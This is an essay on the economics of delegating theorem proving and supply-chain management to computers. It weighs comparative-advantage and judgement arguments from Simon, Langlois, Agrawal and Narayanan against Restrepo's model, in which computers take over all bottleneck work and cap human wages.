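# Delegating Theorem Proving and Supply-Chain Management to Computers: Do People Keep a Complementary Role?

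## What delegation, comparative advantage and judgement mean

Computers have gradually taken over intellectual work, from arithmetic to tasks that once needed a trained specialist. Researchers disagree about what role this leaves for people. Some expect people to keep working beside the machines because they bring perspective and judgement. Others expect machines to take over all the work an economy depends on, and a third group thinks people will stay because someone has to set the aims and understand the results. Theorem proving and supply-chain management are useful test cases because computers have moved into them at different speeds. In both, delegation means handing a task to a computer so that a person no longer performs it, though a person may still assign the task or check the result.

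A theorem is a mathematical statement with a proof, a sequence of steps that leads from accepted assumptions to the statement. A mathematician picks a statement worth proving, guesses how the proof might go, and breaks it into smaller statements called lemmas. The mathematician then looks for a proof of each lemma, often has to backtrack because a lemma turns out to be false, and finally writes up the argument so that other mathematicians can follow it. Some programs search for proofs. A proof assistant, such as Lean, instead checks every step of a proof written in its own language and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The proof may come from a person or from another program. Someone still has to make sure that the statement in Lean means what the mathematician intended.

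A supply-chain manager keeps goods moving from suppliers to customers at a tolerable cost. At a bicycle maker, the manager forecasts how many bicycles the shops will want next spring and orders frames and gears early enough to meet that demand without filling the warehouse. The manager also handles sourcing, which means finding and vetting suppliers, and negotiates prices, delivery dates and who pays when a batch arrives faulty. If a port closes, or the only factory that makes a certain gear burns down, the manager has to find another part or decide which customers will wait. Some of this work is calculation on records the company already holds, but some of it depends on phone calls and on knowing which suppliers keep their promises.

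### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Proving theorems and managing supply chains each involve several tasks, which is why economists study automation task by task. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) defines a job as a combination of several tasks, and an occupation as a combination of jobs with different mixes of tasks. Figures for a whole economy don't show what happens inside those jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a task framework in which firms choose how much labour and equipment to use and which tasks to assign to each. In this framework, tasks shift from workers to machines as the machines get better or cheaper.

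Delegation tends to be gradual on this view because the tasks in a job differ. A program that forecasts well may be useless at placating a supplier, so forecasting is delegated first and the job continues with a different mix of tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, argues that technology can reshape tasks well before occupations disappear. Over two years from early 2023, Upwork postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall, while video and animation, for which people used ChatGPT much less, gained a larger share of postings. In 43 of 63 categories of work, heavy ChatGPT use went with a shrinking share of postings or light use went with a growing one. This comparison is only descriptive, and clients may have had other reasons to hire fewer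 writers.

How easily a task can be separated from the rest of the job also matters. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks. If the bundle is weak, AI takes over one task and the human job narrows. If it is strong, AI improves performance in the job but the person stays. Forecasting next month's demand is probably easy to separate, since figures go in and a number comes out. Negotiating with a supplier whose late deliveries the same manager has handled for a year is probably harder to separate, because whoever takes over needs the history. As Garicano and colleagues put it, labour markets price jobs, not tasks, so a list of the tasks AI can perform is a poor guide to employment on its own.

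Change tends to be gradual, but not always. Task models usually treat tasks as independent, but *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gains from automating tasks also depend on how they are arranged in a workflow. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that smooth technical progress mostly changes the contents of jobs smoothly, but that standardised interfaces between tasks can bring abrupt reorganisation. Lean looks rather like such an interface, since any person or program can submit a proof in the same format. That may be one reason why theorem proving and supply chains have changed at different speeds, though Gans's model is not about mathematics.

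### De Prony's logarithm factory

Delegating arithmetic took well over a century and is now complete. In the 1790s the French revolutionary government ordered new trigonometric and logarithmic tables to go with the decimal metric system. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so astronomers and surveyors relied on printed tables of them. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge, recalled in an 1824 address, *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, that he could not hope to live long enough to finish by the old methods. Then he came across Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in a pin factory and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

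De Prony divided the work among three groups. Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulae. Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulae to work out starting numbers, which they wrote along the top line of each sheet. Seventy or eighty people who needed only addition and subtraction filled in the other 99 lines, each doing 900 to 1,000 sums a day. The figure of seventy or eighty is probably inflated, since surviving pay lists suggest no more than about 25 at a time. De Prony estimated that at most 1 per cent of some 2.3 million numbers came directly from the formulae and the rest came from routine arithmetic.

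The method of differences made this possible. The English mathematician Charles Babbage explained it in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) with the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The differences between neighbouring squares are 3, 5, 7, 9, and the differences between those are always 2. Anyone who starts with 1, 3 and 2 can therefore extend the table by addition alone. Adding 3 to 1 gives the next square, 4. Adding 2 to 3 gives the next difference, 5, and adding 5 to 4 gives the next square, 9. The differences between logarithms never become exactly constant, so the calculators had to supply new starting values at intervals, but the work between those points was still only addition.

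Babbage noted that nine-tenths of the arithmetic workers knew only addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. If the work needed so little understanding, a machine might do it. In an 1822 letter to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, Babbage estimated what a calculating engine would save on tables like de Prony's. One or two mathematicians would be enough, since the formulae now existed. The calculators would pass their starting numbers to the engine, a few superintendents would mind it, and the staff would fall from 96 to 12. Ten years later, in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, Babbage predicted that the remaining mathematicians would turn to finding better ways of converting formulae into numbers for the engine.

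That forecast held up better than the one about staff, at least for the first century. Daston (2017) reports in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that Babbage's engines never went into regular use, and that calculating machines became common in insurance offices and census bureaus only in the early twentieth century. The British Nautical Almanac, which published tables for navigators, began using them around 1930. Until then, its superintendent could ask one experienced "computer" (a person's job title at the time) to work out the Moon's transits and collect the results four or five months later. With machines, the same job required six or seven people and 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparing the work took 20 or 30 per cent of the total effort. It was still at least 20 per cent cheaper. Daston emphasizes the role of the successors to de Prony's seven or eight calculators,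 the people who broke a problem into steps that a machine or a low-paid clerk could follow.

Both sides of the present argument can use this history. For decades the machines created skilled work in organising calculation, and at first they may have raised the number of people employed on it. But nobody now earns a living as a human computer, which suggests that a complementary role can be real but temporary.

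### Absolute and comparative advantage

A producer has an absolute advantage in something if it makes more of it per hour than another producer does. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other output than the other producer would to make the same amount. The numbers below are invented and describe an organisation that needs to prove lemmas and settle supplier disputes.

| | Lemmas per hour | Disputes per hour | Lemmas given up per dispute |
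|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The computer has the absolute advantage in both proving lemmas and settling disputes. But in the time each takes to settle a dispute, the computer could prove five lemmas and the person only one, so the person has the comparative advantage in disputes and should settle them. Suppose one dispute comes in and each has an hour. If the computer settles it in three minutes, it proves 95 lemmas in the other 57 and the person proves one, for a total of 96. If the person settles it, the computer proves lemmas for the whole hour and the total is 100, a gain of four lemmas with the dispute still settled.

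Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, reasoned this way in 1960. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes his example: if computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, computers will make the investments and executives will handle the grievances. Simon expected machines to be technically capable of every human function in organisations within 25 years, but thought people could still have work. His 1960 essay also lists the abilities in which people would keep their greatest advantage. Comparative advantage does not determine whether people would enjoy the work left to them.

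The argument holds only if the person settles disputes as well as the computer does and the computer's time is scarce. If a second computer were free to run, it could settle the dispute without taking three minutes from the first computer's other work, and the organisation would have no reason to pass the dispute to a person.

The example shows that dividing the work yields four more lemmas, but not how much of that gain the person receives or whether it is enough to live on. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that the cost of the computing needed to replicate the person's work caps their wage.

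### Complements, substitutes and formal tasks

Machines complement people when they raise the value of human work, and substitute for people when they lower it. Delegation can do either, and often does both to different people. Automatic telephone switches, one of Langlois's examples, replaced switchboard operators and created work for highly trained technicians and later for programmers. The effect can also vary within one job. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, point out that once a machine takes over one task, the remaining tasks matter more, so the effect on a worker's wage depends on how good that worker is at them. Autor (2026), in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that ride-hailing software removed the need for expertise, presumably knowledge of the streets, and left people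 to do the driving, while accounting software removed supporting tasks and left people the work that requires expertise.

A task is formal if someone can write down exactly its inputs, the permitted steps and the test of success. De Prony's 99 lines of sums were formal, and so is proving a given lemma in Lean or working out an order quantity from a fixed rule. Formal tasks can be extremely hard. A proof that Lean checks in seconds may have taken years to find. Settling a supplier dispute is not formal, since nobody can list in advance every consideration that might count. Conventional software needs explicit rules. Autor contrasts these with tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and cannot fully state. Systems that learn from examples depend less on explicit rules, so a computer may be able to do an informal task even if nobody can write down its rules. But informal tasks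 still lack an exact test, which makes it harder to tell whether the computer has done them well.

Perspective is the ability to see a task in light of its purpose and circumstances. A forecasting program may project last month's jump in bicycle sales into the spring, while a planner with perspective knows that the jump came from a rival's closing-down sale. In mathematics, perspective might mean noticing that a lemma, though provable, doesn't help prove the theorem.

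### Three senses of judgement

Judgement is the term that causes the most trouble, because writers use it for at least three different abilities.

Judgement can mean valuing outcomes. If a shipment of gears is going to be late, the manager can pay for air freight or let customers wait. Even with a perfect forecast of both results, the manager would still have to decide how bad a week's delay is compared with the freight bill. Mathematicians make the same kind of decision when they weigh a short proof that explains why a theorem holds against a long one that only shows that it does.

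Judgement can also mean handling cases the rules do not cover. In a 1921 passage that Langlois quotes, the economist Frank Knight wrote that even a machine tender's job still has a part that requires "conscious judgment, which is to say the meeting of uncertainty". Langlois describes such workers as buffers between an unpredictable world and a process that needs regular inputs, like a physician who turns a patient's complaints into a diagnosis that nurses and pharmacists can act on. A supply-chain manager does the same sort of work when a port closes and no procedure covers it.

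The remaining meaning of judgement is choosing what is worth doing, such as which theorem to attempt, which market to supply, or whether to make bicycles at all. These choices come before any task that a manager or mathematician might delegate.

The three abilities need not go together. A program might reroute freight around a closed port better than any planner, yet have no part in deciding whether the company should sell overseas. People arguing about the future of human work often switch from one meaning to another. Some expect people to keep the judgement because machines fail in unfamiliar situations, a prediction that a better machine could refute. No test of a machine's skill would bear on the claim that people will keep it because only they can say what they want, since that claim is about authority rather than ability. In the dispute example, the computer's rate of 20 settlements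 an hour rests on the assumption that somebody has already decided what a good settlement is.

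## The view that people keep the work that needs judgement

A person can expect humans to keep the work that needs judgement and still expect a great deal from machines. Herbert Simon used comparative advantage to argue that executives would keep some of their work, but he was also among the boldest forecasters of what machines would soon do. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, an address Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Simon stood by the forecasts with three years to go. Chess took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov (Conversable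 Economist, 2020).

In passages that Conversable Economist quotes, Simon and Newell separated two kinds of problem. People can state a well-structured problem explicitly in numbers and solve it by a known method. Ill-structured problems lack at least one of these features. For example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words rather than numbers, and someone judging a school system has only a vague goal to measure it against. Simon and Newell admitted that most of an executive's everyday decisions, and most of the very important ones, were closer to ill-structured problems, for which managers relied on "judgment and intuition". Judgement here means handling cases the rules do not cover. But Simon and Newell thought machines would soon be able to do this too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that narrow a search. Their evidence was a program that looked for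 proofs of theorems.

### Simon's three human advantages

Langlois quotes Simon's 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which lists three areas where people kept their greatest comparative advantage: the use of the brain as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver, the flexible use of the senses and hands, and the use of legs to carry the brain, senses and hands over rough ground to wherever they are needed. The list seems odd at first because Simon wrote in the same essay that it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving within ten years. He expected eyes, hands and legs to take much longer to match.

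The list and the forecast are consistent because the list is about comparative advantage, not absolute advantage. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a short RAND Corporation paper, argued similarly that as the technical problems of programming were solved, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics. Simon gave the example of computers that are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A company would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. The example is now dated, since any phone takes dictation at almost no cost and computer time is no longer scarce.

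Simon also predicted what work people would do. Some would still do small jobs that needed hands and eyes and were not worth automating. Others would maintain the machines, manage whatever was not routine, design products and organisations, or provide personal services. Simon expected people to move gradually out of manual jobs and into design, management and service, and added that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". In 2002, Langlois thought these predictions had held up far better than the ones about chess and theorems.

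### Langlois on why machines stay narrow

Langlois wanted an argument that would still hold as AI improved. He starts from Simon's remark that we can cope with an unpredictable environment either by building something flexible enough to handle it or by simplifying the environment. Early explorers crossed the American West on foot, which is slow but works on almost any ground. Once enough people wanted to make the journey, it was worth laying tracks for locomotives, which are much faster than walkers but useless without rails.

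Factories follow the same pattern. As a market grows, a company can afford to standardise its parts and build a fast machine that does one thing. Langlois calls such machines "idiots-savants" and argues that companies will still want them even if engineers learn to build something cleverer. Langlois gives the example of Dell, which used an automated system to assemble huge numbers of computers to order. The system could not ask after a customer's grandchildren, as the owner of a small computer shop might, but Dell had no reason to pay for that ability. Growth therefore pushes machines into tasks with a clear structure, and people into tasks that involve ambiguity and surprise or need movement and perception.

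Langlois distinguishes two kinds of variation to show where the boundary lies between work for computers and work for people. Parametric variation comes from a known list of possibilities, and structural variation is anything not on the list. A bicycle maker that offers six colours and three frame sizes faces parametric variation, and a computer can easily handle all 18 combinations. A container that arrives full of someone else's goods is an example of structural variation.

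In Langlois's account, people are slow but can cope with structural variation because evolution fitted the human mind to a particular world. Someone getting a midnight snack from the fridge ignores thousands of irrelevant facts without having to consider them first. A general symbol-processing machine has no such background and must work out what to ignore, a difficulty that cognitive scientists call the frame problem.

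Langlois finds support in studies of workplaces. Shoshana Zuboff, in a 1988 book on information technology, described how firms took the most systematic parts of executives' work and gave them to new middle managers and clerks, while the executives kept the rest. In 1964, Robert Blauner compared workers' attitudes in four industries and found that workers in chemical plants, where machines did most of the routine work, liked their jobs better than car assemblers or textile-machine minders did, because they spent their time on maintenance and problem-solving. Both studies fit the argument, but the machines in them could not have done the work that people kept.

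### Does the argument survive general-purpose models?

Today's language models give reason to doubt Langlois's premise that a flexible machine costs more than it is worth. The same model can draft an email to a supplier, read a contract and write a forecasting program. Its developer pays once to train it and spreads the cost over every use, and a customer adapts it to a new task by typing an instruction. Training on large amounts of human writing also gives it much of the background knowledge that Langlois thought was hard to supply.

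High-volume work may well stay with narrow software. A company that receives a million orders in the same electronic format has no reason to use a language model to read each one. People kept the exceptions partly because nobody would build a machine for a problem that turns up twice a year, but a general-purpose model is already available when such a problem turns up. General-purpose models therefore threaten the human side of Langlois's division of labour more than the machine side.

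The best reply I know of is a July 2026 conference keynote by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?*

Narayanan argues that, for now, an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. A company automating a high-stakes task therefore needs either purpose-built software or a person to supervise a general-purpose model. Once the company counts the cost of mistakes, either of these may still be the cheaper choice. This preserves Langlois's conclusion, but it again relies on a limit of present AI, which Langlois hoped to avoid.

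### Prediction and judgement

Economists have made a more exact case based on judgement, by which they mean valuing outcomes. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) compared the falling cost of prediction with the earlier fall in the cost of arithmetic, and asked what cheaper prediction would make more valuable. They answered with a formal model in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019). They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, and treat recent progress in AI as progress in prediction.

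In the standard theory of decisions, a person chooses an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ. Each combination of action and state has a payoff, *u*(*x*, θ), and the person picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Prediction gives information about θ. The standard theory assumes that the person already knows *u*, whereas Agrawal and colleagues assume that someone has to work it out, and they call this work judgement. For example, a bank's software may estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but somebody still has to decide how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief.

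Suppose the bicycle maker can stay with its usual gear supplier, which is worth 5 to the company, or switch to a new one with two factories. One factory ships late but makes gears that last for years, and the other ships on time but makes gears that wear out quickly. The two factories are equally likely to fill the order. One outcome is worth 12 and the other minus 6.

Without a forecast, switching is worth 3 on average (half of 12 plus half of minus 6), so the company stays and gets 5. A perfect forecast of which factory will fill the order lets the company switch when switching would gain 12 and stay when switching would lose 6. It then gets 12 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 8.5, so the forecast is worth 3.5.

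That calculation holds only if someone knows which outcome is the good one. A maker of touring bicycles may care most about gears that last, while one that supplies a discount chain may lose the contract if it delivers late. If the software forecasts that the gears will be durable but late, and nobody has worked out what that means for the company, switching could still be worth either 12 or minus 6. The average is still 3, so the company still doesn't switch, and the perfect forecast has added nothing.

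Judgement also takes time. The company could have 5 at once, so with a perfect forecast, thinking is worthwhile only if more than about 59 per cent of the 8.5 is left after the delay. A manager who needs months to work out the values is no use, even to a company with perfect software.

In the full model, the company values the two outcomes separately, so both may turn out to be good or both bad. A manager who finds that both are good can switch without a forecast, so judgement has some value of its own. With the numbers above, judgement and prediction are complements when between about 59 and 88 per cent of the payoff survives the delay, meaning that faster judgement makes a forecast more valuable. Above 88 per cent, the manager is quick enough to start working through both outcomes without waiting for a forecast. Further gains in speed then make the forecast less valuable, and the two become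 substitutes. Better prediction therefore does not always raise the value of human judgement, even in a model where only people can judge.

Agrawal and colleagues also reach a less familiar conclusion, that people would keep the decisions that are neither common nor very rare. In common situations, a company already knows the best action and can program it. In very rare ones, it has no useful forecast and falls back on a default, such as staying with the usual supplier, which a machine can also follow. In between, a forecast exists but nobody has yet written down the best action, so people have to judge. Simon and Langlois expect people to handle surprises, but here a standing rule may handle the biggest ones. I doubt this holds for supply chains. The model's safe action has the same payoff in every state of the world, but staying with the usual supplier fails if that supplier's factory burns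 down.

### What stops a machine learning the values?

In the model, people keep the work that needs judgement only because Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgement requires a person. Their reason is that AI had no way to infer human payoffs beyond simple experiments in closed environments. They also describe a way around this assumption. Self-driving cars work because people can say in advance what a car should do in most situations, and programmers can write those judgements into the machine. Better prediction may involve people in more decisions at first, which gives a company more of their decisions to study and turn into rules.

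A machine can also learn values from people's choices. Burck describes an early attempt by Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT, who analysed how an investment trust officer picked securities, then wrote a program to pick them the same way. In several tests, the program predicted the officer's portfolios with great accuracy, down to the number of shares. Clarkson had to study the officer's reasoning step by step, but current software could estimate how a company weighs late delivery against wear from records of several thousand purchases, without anyone explaining the trade-off.

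Learning people's values from their past choices works less well for rare decisions. A company that changes its main supplier once in ten years leaves few examples to learn from, and those examples reflect mistakes as well as values. A manager who never switched may have valued the supplier's punctuality, or may have been too busy to look at alternatives. People also often discover what they want only when they face a choice. Agrawal and colleagues assume this in their basic model, in which judgement means thinking afresh about each decision and does not carry over to the next. A program might still predict the manager's conclusion, but past choices would be weaker evidence.

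Critics in the 1960s attributed the difficulty to human motives. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck quotes, argued that people pursue many aims at once even when they think they are pursuing one, and that the standards for a good business or moral decision are just as complicated. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler gave the example of a computer that plots a new highway from physical measurements and overlooks how ugly the road will be. The example is somewhat less persuasive now, because a language model trained on thousands of complaints about ugly roads may well mention the problem unprompted. It still cannot determine how much extra the town should pay for a prettier route, unless the town has accepted its estimate of what residents want.

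### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan considers whole jobs rather than single decisions, and divides knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering the result. In software, deciding means understanding customers, writing specifications and planning. Executing means coding and debugging. Delivering means testing the program, fitting it into a customer's systems, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. Fortune (2026) describes a slide Narayanan used that shows this work as two hamburgers, with execution as the patty and deciding and delivering as the buns. The traditional hamburger has a thick patty and modest buns, while the one with AI has a very thin patty and much larger buns.

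How much AI can speed up software work depends on how much of that work is execution. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan puts execution at perhaps a third of the work before AI arrived. If so, even instant execution would cut the time per project by only a third, and the same team could finish at most 50 per cent more projects. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a longer AI as Normal Technology essay by Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents brought an eight-fold increase in lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as strong evidence that the human layers are the bottleneck. The figures are consistent with that, but releases may also have grown larger, and teams may not yet have learned how to use so much code.

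Narayanan and Kapoor give separate reasons why people will keep each of the outer layers, deciding and delivering. Deciding takes judgement about what is worth doing, which requires a grasp of what users need, what the market wants and what the organisation can afford. AI will make more of these decisions, but it will do so for competitors too, so the decisions will stop giving a company an edge and people will move on to harder ones. Delivering resists automation because a team has to answer for what it ships. Even if AI became reliable enough to ship code without human checks, societies could keep people accountable through law and professional norms. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

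Evidence from working programmers supports the need for supervision, at least for now. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a dataset of conversations between open-source developers and coding agents, in which developers kept only 44 per cent of the agents' code in the work they finally saved. Code that agents wrote largely unsupervised introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code written by humans alone. The developers had volunteered to log their sessions, so they may not be typical.

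The account is weaker on how much human work the outer layers will need. Delivery includes both checking the output and taking responsibility for it, and these can be separated. Testing a program takes many hours, and an agent can do a growing share of it, while taking responsibility may require only a signature. If agents did most of the checking, one engineer could legally answer for the output that ten answer for today. The argument about harder decisions has a similar gap, because the fact that more complex software creates more decisions does not show that people will be better than machines at making them. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite steady demand for software engineers, radiologists and translators, but employment figures are a separate test with their own problems.

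### Capability and reliability

Much therefore depends on whether agents can work unsupervised. Narayanan separates capability, the share of tasks an agent can complete, from reliability, how dependably it completes them. Suppose two agents each succeed 70 per cent of the time. One always completes the same 70 tasks in a hundred and always fails at the other 30, so a company can delegate those 70 and keep people on the rest. The other has a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, so someone has to check all its work.

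Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times and score it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The first agent has a *p* of 1 or 0 on every task, so it scores 1, the maximum. The second has a *p* of 0.7 on every task, so it scores 0.16. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would rank the two agents equally.

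Consistency is one of four dimensions in the study, which uses twelve measures. Robustness is whether an agent copes with small changes, such as a customer who asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Safety is how much damage it does when it breaks a rule. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a single catastrophe among 99 good runs.

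They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. In the keynote, Narayanan said reliability had improved by five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply. This is good evidence that reliability had improved more slowly than capability by early 2026. It is weaker evidence about the stronger models that developers have released since.

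Under the formula, a very capable agent is also consistent. One that succeeds 99 per cent of the time on every task scores 0.96 for consistency. It may still be unsafe, since the remaining one per cent may include deleting a customer database. A company deciding whether to delegate will also compare the agent with its staff, whose performance also varies. Narayanan expects reliability to improve and automation to get easier. Until then, agents should do better as collaborators, where some unpredictability can even help, for instance when a writer wants unexpected ideas.

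### Why adaptation might take decades

Narayanan thinks even a reliable agent would not transform work at once. The AI as Normal Technology keynote describes four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations then restructure around them. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software.

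The main precedent is electricity. Factories once ran on a single large steam engine, which drove machines throughout the building by gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric generator and gained little. They benefited more from electricity's ability to go wherever a machine needs it, which let them lay out the factory around the assembly line. This reorganisation took about 40 years, because it also required changes to labour law and to how firms trained and hired workers. Narayanan lists comparable obstacles for AI: connecting models to existing systems, giving them the tacit knowledge of a profession, and revising regulations that forbid some uses. A laboratory cannot remove these obstacles by releasing a better model.

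One precedent is weak support for a forecast of decades. A factory owner had to rebuild walls and replace machinery, whereas an AI agent can use the screens and email accounts a company already has, and can do part of the reorganising itself. New firms have no old layout to change. Narayanan also makes the forecast conditional on there being no discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Narayanan doubts that even this would quickly put everyone out of work, because many limits lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for instance, may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients.

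That reply is persuasive for medicine and fairly persuasive for supply chains, where a better plan still has to deal with old software, existing contracts and unresponsive suppliers. It is not very persuasive for finding proofs, because a mathematician who receives a proof in Lean can check it in seconds without running a trial, rebuilding a factory or asking a regulator.

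## The view that machines can displace people from all essential work

Most reasons to expect people to keep the work that needs judgement rest on the limits of machines, which may be unreliable or take years to fit into an organisation. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo asks what would happen to work and pay without those limits, and concludes that computers would take over all the work the economy needs to grow. People could still have jobs, and on average might earn more than before, but the economy would barely change if half of them stopped working.

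### Restrepo's two premises

Restrepo assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as knowing how to turn compute into any kind of useful work. For every kind of work, some finite but possibly enormous amount of compute can then match what a person does in an hour. Computers could therefore do all of this work, but firms may still leave much of it to people because the computing costs too much.

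The premise covers physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and even social work such as therapy. Some patients may insist on a human therapist, but Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. An AI therapist could match the best in the world, know the patient thoroughly and be available at any hour. If that took a lot of compute, it would count in the model as a high cost of replacing the human therapist.

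The other premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Restrepo cites estimates that put the world's computing capacity at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ today, and that the eventual limit may be as high as 10⁵⁴. The number of people stays fixed in the model.

These premises are stipulations, not forecasts. Restrepo wrote the paper for a conference whose participants had to accept that AGI exists and then do the economics, as the economists Benzell and Fradkin explain in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*

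### Bottleneck and supplementary work

For the economy to keep growing, bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable, whereas supplementary work can stay fixed without becoming unaffordable. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, advancing science, making decisions, and logistics and delivery. Crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics may be supplementary. Supply-chain management therefore seems to be bottleneck work, as does the mathematics that the sciences depend on.

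The word "bottleneck" has caused some confusion. Fradkin, who attended the conference, reports that participants wanted Restrepo to choose another term because they used "bottleneck" for a step that AI cannot yet do, such as supplying a bank account number. In Restrepo's sense, work can be a bottleneck whether a person or a computer does it.

The proof that computers eventually take over all bottleneck work applies once computers can do everything. Firms could then spread them evenly across every kind of work, and output would grow in step with compute, with no upper limit. Suppose firms instead left one kind of bottleneck work entirely to people. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of this work could not keep growing, and by the definition of a bottleneck its value would rise without limit, while compute became more plentiful and no more expensive. Eventually the work would be worth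 more than the compute needed to do it, and firms would switch to computers.

Supplementary work can remain with people because its value need not keep rising. A computer could run a hotel's front desk, but the same computing power might always be worth more in fusion research.

### Why comparative advantage does not keep people in bottleneck work

This seems to contradict the argument from comparative advantage, which implied that the person in the earlier example would have a job settling disputes. In that example, a computer could prove 100 lemmas or settle 20 disputes an hour, and a person could prove one lemma or settle one dispute. Restrepo replies that David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist behind the theory, never showed that both sides must specialise. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises. If the other is large enough, it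 makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

In the conference slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo imagines AI making all the bread and people making all the wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread grows while the supply of wine stays the same. Plenty of bread with hardly any wine is of little value to people, so computers should make wine as well.

The same applies to lemmas and disputes when the organisation needs many of both. Suppose it sells a package that takes ten lemmas and one settled dispute. If one computer only proves lemmas and one person only settles disputes, in an hour they produce 100 lemmas and one settlement, which is enough for one package with 90 lemmas left over. If the computer instead spends 18 minutes on disputes and the other 42 on lemmas, it settles six disputes and proves 70 lemmas. Together with the person's one settlement, that is enough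 for seven packages. With ten computers, the total is 67 packages, and the person still settles one of the 67 disputes.

The person is doing the right job in every case. But the computer can always settle one more dispute by proving five fewer lemmas, so the organisation will never pay the person more than the value of five lemmas per dispute.

### The ceiling on pay

If all work is bottleneck work, output in Restrepo's model eventually settles at

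*Y* = *A*(*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*)*H*(*s*))

*Y* is the economy's output, *Q* is its total compute, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. *H*(*s*) is the number of people with skill *s*. CEU(*s*), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to match one of those people at the work where they are hardest to replace. Σ is the sum over all skills.

Restrepo can count people as extra computers in the formula because an hour of human work saves the compute that would otherwise have done it. People contribute most by doing whatever saves the most compute. The model also has constant returns to scale, so doubling both people and compute doubles output. Output is then proportional to machine compute plus human work, measured by the compute it saves.

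In the example, an hour of a person's work saves a hundredth of a computer-hour if spent on lemmas and a twentieth if spent on disputes. The person's CEU is the larger of these, one twentieth, so one computer and one person together count as 1.05 computers. A computer alone can make 6⅔ packages an hour, so the two make seven, which matches the total above.

Employers in a competitive market pay people what they add to output, so the wage for skill *s* is *A* × CEU(*s*). For the person settling disputes, this is one twentieth of the value of a computer-hour. If a computer-hour costs 400 dollars, the person can earn at most 20 dollars an hour. If it costs 40 dollars, they can earn at most 2. The job is otherwise the same and the person still has a comparative advantage in disputes, so the role can remain even though it pays much less.

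Better software lowers the ceiling too. Suppose new software lets the computer settle 200 disputes an hour instead of 20, while an hour of computer time still costs 400 dollars. An hour of the person's work settling disputes is now worth 2 dollars, so the person would do better to prove lemmas for 4 dollars. An article on Econlib, an economics website, argues that machines amplify people's comparative advantage in judgement, but accepts that the wage floor drops if compute becomes cheap enough.

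Before AGI, extra machines can make human work more valuable because only people can do some of the essential tasks. In the limiting case, the formula adds people and compute together, so machines no longer complement people, and one more computer leaves the value of an hour of human work unchanged.

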